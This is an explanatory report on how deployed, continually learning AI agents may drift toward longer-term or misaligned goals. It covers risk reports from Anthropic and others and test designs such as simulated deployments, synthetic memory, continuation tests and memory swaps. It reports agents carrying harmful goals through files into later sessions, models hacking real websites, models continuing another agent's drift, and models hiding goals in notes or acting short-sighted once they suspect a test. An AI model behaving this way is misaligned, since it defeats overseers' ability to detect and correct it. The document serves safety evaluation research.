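These positions all treat continual changes to the weights as a serious problem for current tests. They differ mainly on how much readable notes help, and the notebook incident supports both sides. The notes were plain text, but nobody looked at them for three days, until slow progress made someone suspicious. Once someone opened the notebook, they could see what had happened. Readable memory makes a change much easier to find and undo, but developers still can't assume from tests with an empty memory that no change will happen.

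### What companies say in their risk reports

Anthropic has written the most about this. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and described it as limited. The April update on Mythos Preview argued that someone would probably notice if misalignment spread between instances, and applied the same argument to a single long session that goes through compaction.

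In its April update, Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. It named two ways this could be wrong: the model might have hidden such a tendency, or the tests might never have brought it out. Anthropic thought that using real internal data had greatly reduced the second risk. It thought the remaining risk, which is also the weakness in premise 2, came from changes in how staff used the model, such as heavy use of a new scaffold.

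Mallen reviewed these reports for Redwood Research in May 2026. He thought Anthropic's analysis of the spread of misalignment during deployment was largely good but seemed ad hoc, because Anthropic never referred to it in the later sections that gave the overall verdicts. In those sections, Anthropic implicitly assumed that the model's motives at the start of deployment would represent its motives throughout. He recommended that Anthropic discuss how stable those motives are and add the spread of misalignment between instances to its list of risks.

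Mallen also doubted that a company could rely for long on its record of earlier deployments. If none of them had shown anything like this spread, that would be some evidence about the next deployment, but weaker evidence if the next model were more capable. A model without a good opportunity may also not try, so attempts might be concentrated where they could succeed. He was also unsure that the record would stay clean. The notebook incident, which Anthropic disclosed in August, is a mild example of the kind of spread he had in mind.

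Other companies had covered much less. According to Mallen, the system cards for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model. Google had acknowledged "goal drift" in a general paper on safety, and OpenAI's card reported more relevant evidence than the other two, for example about monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark combined its evidence into an overall assessment but didn't mention that misalignment could spread during deployment.

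Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One claim in the report is close to premise 4. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, the company considers it "highly unlikely" that models would misbehave in deployment if the same kind of behaviour had not appeared in training. This claim supports a broader one about severe misalignment across a wide range of inputs. Anthropic was less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, which an unusual set of notes might produce.

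In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether that distinction is reassuring, since the context could simply be that the model is confident it isn't in a test. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it expects. One of its evaluations had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three of those cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

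The August report also describes a review that Anthropic now does before its staff use a new model widely. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence for this review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and at first it used its unreleased Model 2 only where controls were better. Judging a new model by an older checkpoint requires assuming something like premise 3, even before the model has any memories of its own.

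OpenAI's approach to GPT-6 Astra in September also relies heavily on what the model is like at release. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model's alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks makes the test more like deployment, but a set of past tasks can't include the notes and habits a system will accumulate later.

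Monitoring can catch some of those later changes, and OpenAI has extended it to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning seems to be the harder part to monitor, since Forkast reports that monitors that see only the model's actions do better with Astra than they did with Sol.

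## How can a goal horizon be measured again during deployment?

Ideally, a developer would repeat the trade-off test, in which a model chooses between a reward now and a larger one later, every time the deployed system changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each of its users. A company with a million users would have a million systems to test, and each could keep changing. Developers therefore have to test a few systems and draw conclusions about the rest, or limit how much any of them can change.

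### Simulating a long deployment

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies of a system through many simulated sessions before release. Testers can script the sessions, have software play users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. The copies learn as the product would, through notes, weight updates or both. At regular intervals, the testers switch learning off, measure what each copy can do and tends to do, then let it continue.

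Measurements over many runs show which patterns of behaviour the system can reach and how often. They also provide training data for a monitor that forecasts a live system's later behaviour from its current state and the work it is about to do.

The proposal covers behaviour in general. To detect longer horizons, a tester would add the trade-off test to each round of measurements and plot $w$, the weight a copy gives to later sessions, against simulated months. Because learning is off during the measurements, the copy would keep no memory of the test.

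Most of the testing effort comes from the number of runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of deployments develop a longer horizon, a tester needs about 300 independent runs with no cases, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At 100 sessions per run, that is 30,000 sessions. Even after such a result, a rate just under 1% could still affect nearly 10,000 of a million users.

Forecasts could also fail for the same reason that long-range weather forecasts do. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that tiny differences between two systems might grow exponentially with experience. Suppose that an error of size $\delta$ in measuring the system's state grows to $\delta e^{\lambda n}$ after $n$ sessions, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches $\Delta$. The forecast then works for

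$$n^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

sessions. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, measuring the state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 23 sessions. One pair of runs that diverge in this way would show that a system has the problem, but no number of orderly runs can rule it out.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, an essay in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, recommends building such simulations but leaves open whether anyone can get around these obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe one working example of forecasting, a much more modest statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single context.

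Situational awareness makes a simulation less informative when the system stays short-sighted in it. A long simulation gives the system many chances to notice that its users aren't real, and it could then act short-sighted for the remaining simulated months. A monitor trained on those runs would learn to forecast short-sightedness. But if a copy becomes more far-sighted in the simulation, that is still good evidence that the live system could too.

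### Testing with synthetic memory

A faster method is for testers to write the notes themselves instead of waiting for months of experience to produce them. They make the memory as large as the product's would be after, for example, six months, load it into the released checkpoint and run the trade-off test. They can then change one line at a time. If the model chooses the later reward only when the notes contain "always leave the code ready for next year's migration", that note lengthens the system's horizon. In Redwood Research's essay on the spread of misaligned values, Mallen also suggests asking the model to help write memories that contain misaligned ideas, to see how readily the ideas spread.

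Mallen objects that real notes come from long chains of cause and effect that testers would struggle to imitate. Redwood Research's essay adds that testers can't reproduce the cumulative selection that determines which notes stay in memory.

A hypothetical example shows how much selection could matter. An assistant writes 1,000 notes in its first week, 10 of them about long-term plans. Each time the system cleans up its memory, a long-term note has a 99% chance of surviving and an ordinary note has a 90% chance, perhaps because ordinary notes go out of date sooner. After 50 clean-ups, about 11 notes are left, and 6 of those are long-term. If a tester filled a synthetic memory with typical first-week notes, only 1% of them would be long-term, compared with more than half of the notes that survive in the real memory.

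Testers could instead take the notes from a simulated deployment. Those notes would record things that actually happened in the simulation and would have gone through real clean-ups, but producing them costs as much as running the simulation. Mallen also points out that some failures may appear only after more experience than an auditing budget can pay for.

An invented memory may also reveal the test. If a note from March refers to a workaround that isn't in any file, a situationally aware model has reason to suspect a test and take the immediate reward. Comparing two versions of the memory is then less useful too, because the model may be hiding its preference in both.

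### Starting from misbehaviour already under way

In a continuation test, testers take a transcript in which an agent has begun to misbehave, cut it off partway and present it to a model as the model's own earlier work. They see whether the model continues the misbehavior, stops or reports the problem. The experiment in which newer models took over an investment fund from a drifting GPT-4o mini was a test of this kind, and some of the newer models continued the drift. Such tests take little compute, since the model may need to produce only one more step.

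Models can sometimes tell that they didn't write the transcript they are asked to continue. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave models transcripts of seriously misaligned behaviour to continue, then asked them whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 said they were not in 88% of cases. If such a model refuses to continue, it may be well behaved, or it may only have noticed that someone else wrote the text. In a real deployment, the earlier misbehaviour would be its own. The researchers warn that developers could therefore overestimate a model's alignment.

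The 88% figure has no control, because the researchers had no transcripts of the model really misbehaving that badly. To get a control, they used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. When the insertion was in its reasoning or in an earlier turn, it also went back to its usual preference in about a quarter of cases without identifying the text as foreign. Asking a model whether it noticed an insertion therefore misses part of the effect.

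A model can also fail to recognize its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding transcripts. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags, which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned as a clue to authorship. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

A developer with a live system can test it on better material by copying it in the middle of a real job and letting the copy continue from its own history. This avoids the problem of testing the system on a history that isn't its own, but it only works where the system has already misbehaved.

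A continuation test alone measures how readily a model continues the behavior in a transcript, whether that behavior serves a short-term or a long-term goal. To learn about the model's horizon, testers could compare how often it continues two kinds of transcript. In one, the agent neglects today's task to prepare for later sessions, and in the other it neglects the task just to finish early. A model that continues the first more often may have goals that extend to later sessions, but that pattern may also be easier to copy.

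### Swapping the weights and the memory

If a deployed system has become more far-sighted, the developer needs to know whether the change is in the model or in its notes. One way to find out is to run the same trade-off test on four versions of the system, combining the released or updated weights with an empty or accumulated memory. These invented results give the share of 400 trials in which each version chose the later reward:

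| | Empty memory | Six months of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at release | 4% | 40% |
| Updated weights | 6% | 70% |

The notes alone raise the share by 36 percentage points. The new weights alone raise it by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Confirming a difference that small would take more than 900 trials per version. The notes and new weights together raise the share by 66 points, 28 more than the sum of their separate effects.

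In this example, the long-term goal depends on the notes, and further training has made the model more responsive to them. Deleting the notes would bring the system close to its tested behaviour. If training had given the model a long-term goal of its own, the updated model would often have chosen the later reward even with an empty memory.

All four versions have to get the same offer, including a working way to pass something on to a later session. Otherwise the versions with notes would also be better able to affect later sessions, and the test couldn't separate that ability from a longer goal horizon. All four also need the same accurate information about how likely the later reward is to arrive, since a model may have learned from its notes that such promises are usually kept.

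The notes could have raised either $g$ or $w$ in the earlier formula $5npw + g > 2$. Testers can tell which by changing the size of the later reward. If only $g$ has risen, a larger reward makes no difference.

Published experiments cover only parts of this comparison. Das and colleagues gave one model's notes to another, and also tested agents without the memory tool. Without the tool, agents wrote the harmful goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and in 11% of runs a later session still carried it out. Testers who want to start an agent with an empty memory therefore need to clear its files as well. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends designs in which the memory can be detached from the model, which the swap comparison requires.

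The comparison takes 1,600 short trials and requires far fewer resources than a simulated deployment. But the developer has to keep the released checkpoint and copies of real memories, which may contain private information about users. The old model may also misread notes that a newer model wrote for itself.

A situationally aware model could distort a comparison of its behavior with and without its notes. If it normally has six months of notes and suddenly finds none, it may infer that it is being tested and so choose the immediate reward. The notes would then seem to have a larger effect than they do. Testers can check for this by adding a run with neutral notes of the same length.

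*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses the more ambitious remedy of simulating the real task and restricting the agent's memory, so that the agent doesn't know whether or how many times it has faced the choice before.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent faces nine simulated choices and then a real one, and can't tell them apart. If it makes the far-sighted choice in a simulation, the developer never deploys it. An agent that makes this choice with probability $q$ each time gets to make it in reality with probability

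$$q(1-q)^9,$$

which is never more than about 4%. An agent that could recognize the real choice would succeed every time.

A developer can measure the goal horizon again even when the memory is part of what it wants to test. It can start many copies of the model from the same saved state, including all the notes, and give each copy simulated choices with no record of the other copies. But the choices have to look real to the model.

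### Repeating character training

Developers could also try to keep the model's goals from changing by adding a little character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of values, before each daily release. This suggestion is modeled on Cursor's five-hour loop, which Jackson and colleagues tested on coding. They did not report any character training in the loop. Their results suggest that such a schedule is practical, but are not evidence that it keeps a model's values stable.

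Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to testing the idea. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a list of rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking them. One version rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, models first trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the rules on some of the other prompts throughout, the rate still reached 65%. In coding tasks that rewarded cheating, continued training on the rules did not reduce cheating.

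*Context Awareness* reports a more encouraging result from Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model. The researchers gave it 11 characters, then fine-tuned each version on the kind of harmful data that tends to cause much wider misbehaviour. Every character, including those with no obvious connection to safety, lowered the rate of seriously misaligned answers.

These results are compatible, because *Context Awareness* measured how far the damage spread, while Khursheed and colleagues mainly measured the behaviour that the training rewarded. After training that rewarded cheating in code, their character-trained models still cheated less than the original on a different kind of task. Neither study measured goal horizons, but the results suggest that character training may help prevent a longer horizon from arising as a side effect of other training. It would probably help less if the deployment reward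 favoured long-term investment, for example by pooling a user's sessions.

Frequent correction can also settle at an unsafe level. Suppose that each day's deployment training adds $u$ to the weight $w$, and the character training that follows removes a fraction $k$ of the total. Then $w$ settles at

$$w^* = \frac{u(1-k)}{k}.$$

With $u = 0.001$ and $k = 5\%$, that is 0.019. This is more than four times 0.0044, the value at which the model in the earlier example starts investing in a deployment of 100 sessions. The training would have to remove about 19% every day to keep the value below that threshold.

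Character training doesn't measure a model's goal horizon, so the developer still needs a trade-off test before and after each round. A model's statements about its values would be a poor substitute. After the training on harmful requests, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning in which the model argued that its rules did not apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. A situationally aware model could similarly claim to have short-term goals and find reasons to make exceptions.

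### Keeping old evidence valid

The less a system can change, the longer its old test results stay useful. A cap on the change per session isn't enough, because small changes add up. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that are "contractive", meaning that differences between two copies shrink over time if both go through the same experience. If each session can change behaviour by at most $c$, and old differences shrink by a factor $q$ per session, the total difference never exceeds

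$$c + qc + q^2c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-q}.$$

If $c$ is half a percentage point and $q = 0.9$, the limit is 5 points, however long the system runs. The drawback is that the system gradually forgets what it has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the period that forecasts can cover, and pausing or undoing its learning when the system becomes unpredictable.

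A cap on behaviour limits all kinds of change and doesn't detect longer horizons. In the earlier example with one later session, $w$ could rise from 0 to 0.4 without affecting the model's choice. Limits on the amount of stored text or the size of weight updates have an advantage over tests because they don't depend on the model revealing its preferences.

Readable memory makes it easier to find a long-term goal stated in the notes. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends storing as much learning as possible in text, perhaps including the updates that matter most for safety. In one technique, a second model rewrites the system prompt in response to rewards, but this doesn't yet perform as well as training the weights. Readers still miss things, as the model that screened notes for Das and colleagues did. Mallen warns that a model may find it easy to hide a goal in ordinary-looking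 text, and a model that knows people read its notes has a reason to do so.

A developer could also give test results an expiry date. Let $r$ be the probability that the system already had a beyond-episode goal when it passed the test, and $h$ the chance of acquiring one in each later session. The result stays valid for $n$ sessions as long as

$$1 - (1-r)(1-h)^n$$

is below the risk that the developer accepts. Take $r = 2.4\%$, as in the earlier example, and an accepted risk of 5%. If 30,000 simulated sessions produced no case, $h$ is probably below 0.01%, and the result lasts about 270 sessions. A heavy user could reach that in a month and a light user in a year, so it makes more sense to count sessions than days. The estimate of $h$ assumes that the simulation was realistic and that the risk doesn't grow as notes accumulate.

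Some events should trigger a new assessment before the expiry date:

- The operator connects a memory that other agents can write to.
- A new model takes over an old model's notes.
- The operator changes the scaffold, or lets one task run for longer than any task in the tests.
- The developer starts to reward results over a longer period.
- A live system's measurements fall outside the range that the simulations predicted.

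A developer can see most of these changes without testing the model, so a situationally aware model can't easily hide them. They show that the horizon could have changed, and the new assessment is needed to find out whether it did.

Repeating the same test may also miss misalignment that develops as a system is modified. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that if developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at every step. They don't think this always holds.

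A fixed test can miss the same goal at every update. Suppose that a company releases 1,750 updates a year, each with a 0.1% chance of adding a long-term goal, and that its test catches 90% of such goals. If the misses are random, the test will probably catch a missed goal at the next update, five hours later. But if the test misses a goal because it never offers the kind of reward the model pursues, it will miss that goal every time, and the chance that the system has an undetected long-term goal after a year is about 16%. Each new assessment therefore needs some offers that earlier ones did not include, and the developer has to keep those offers out of the training data.
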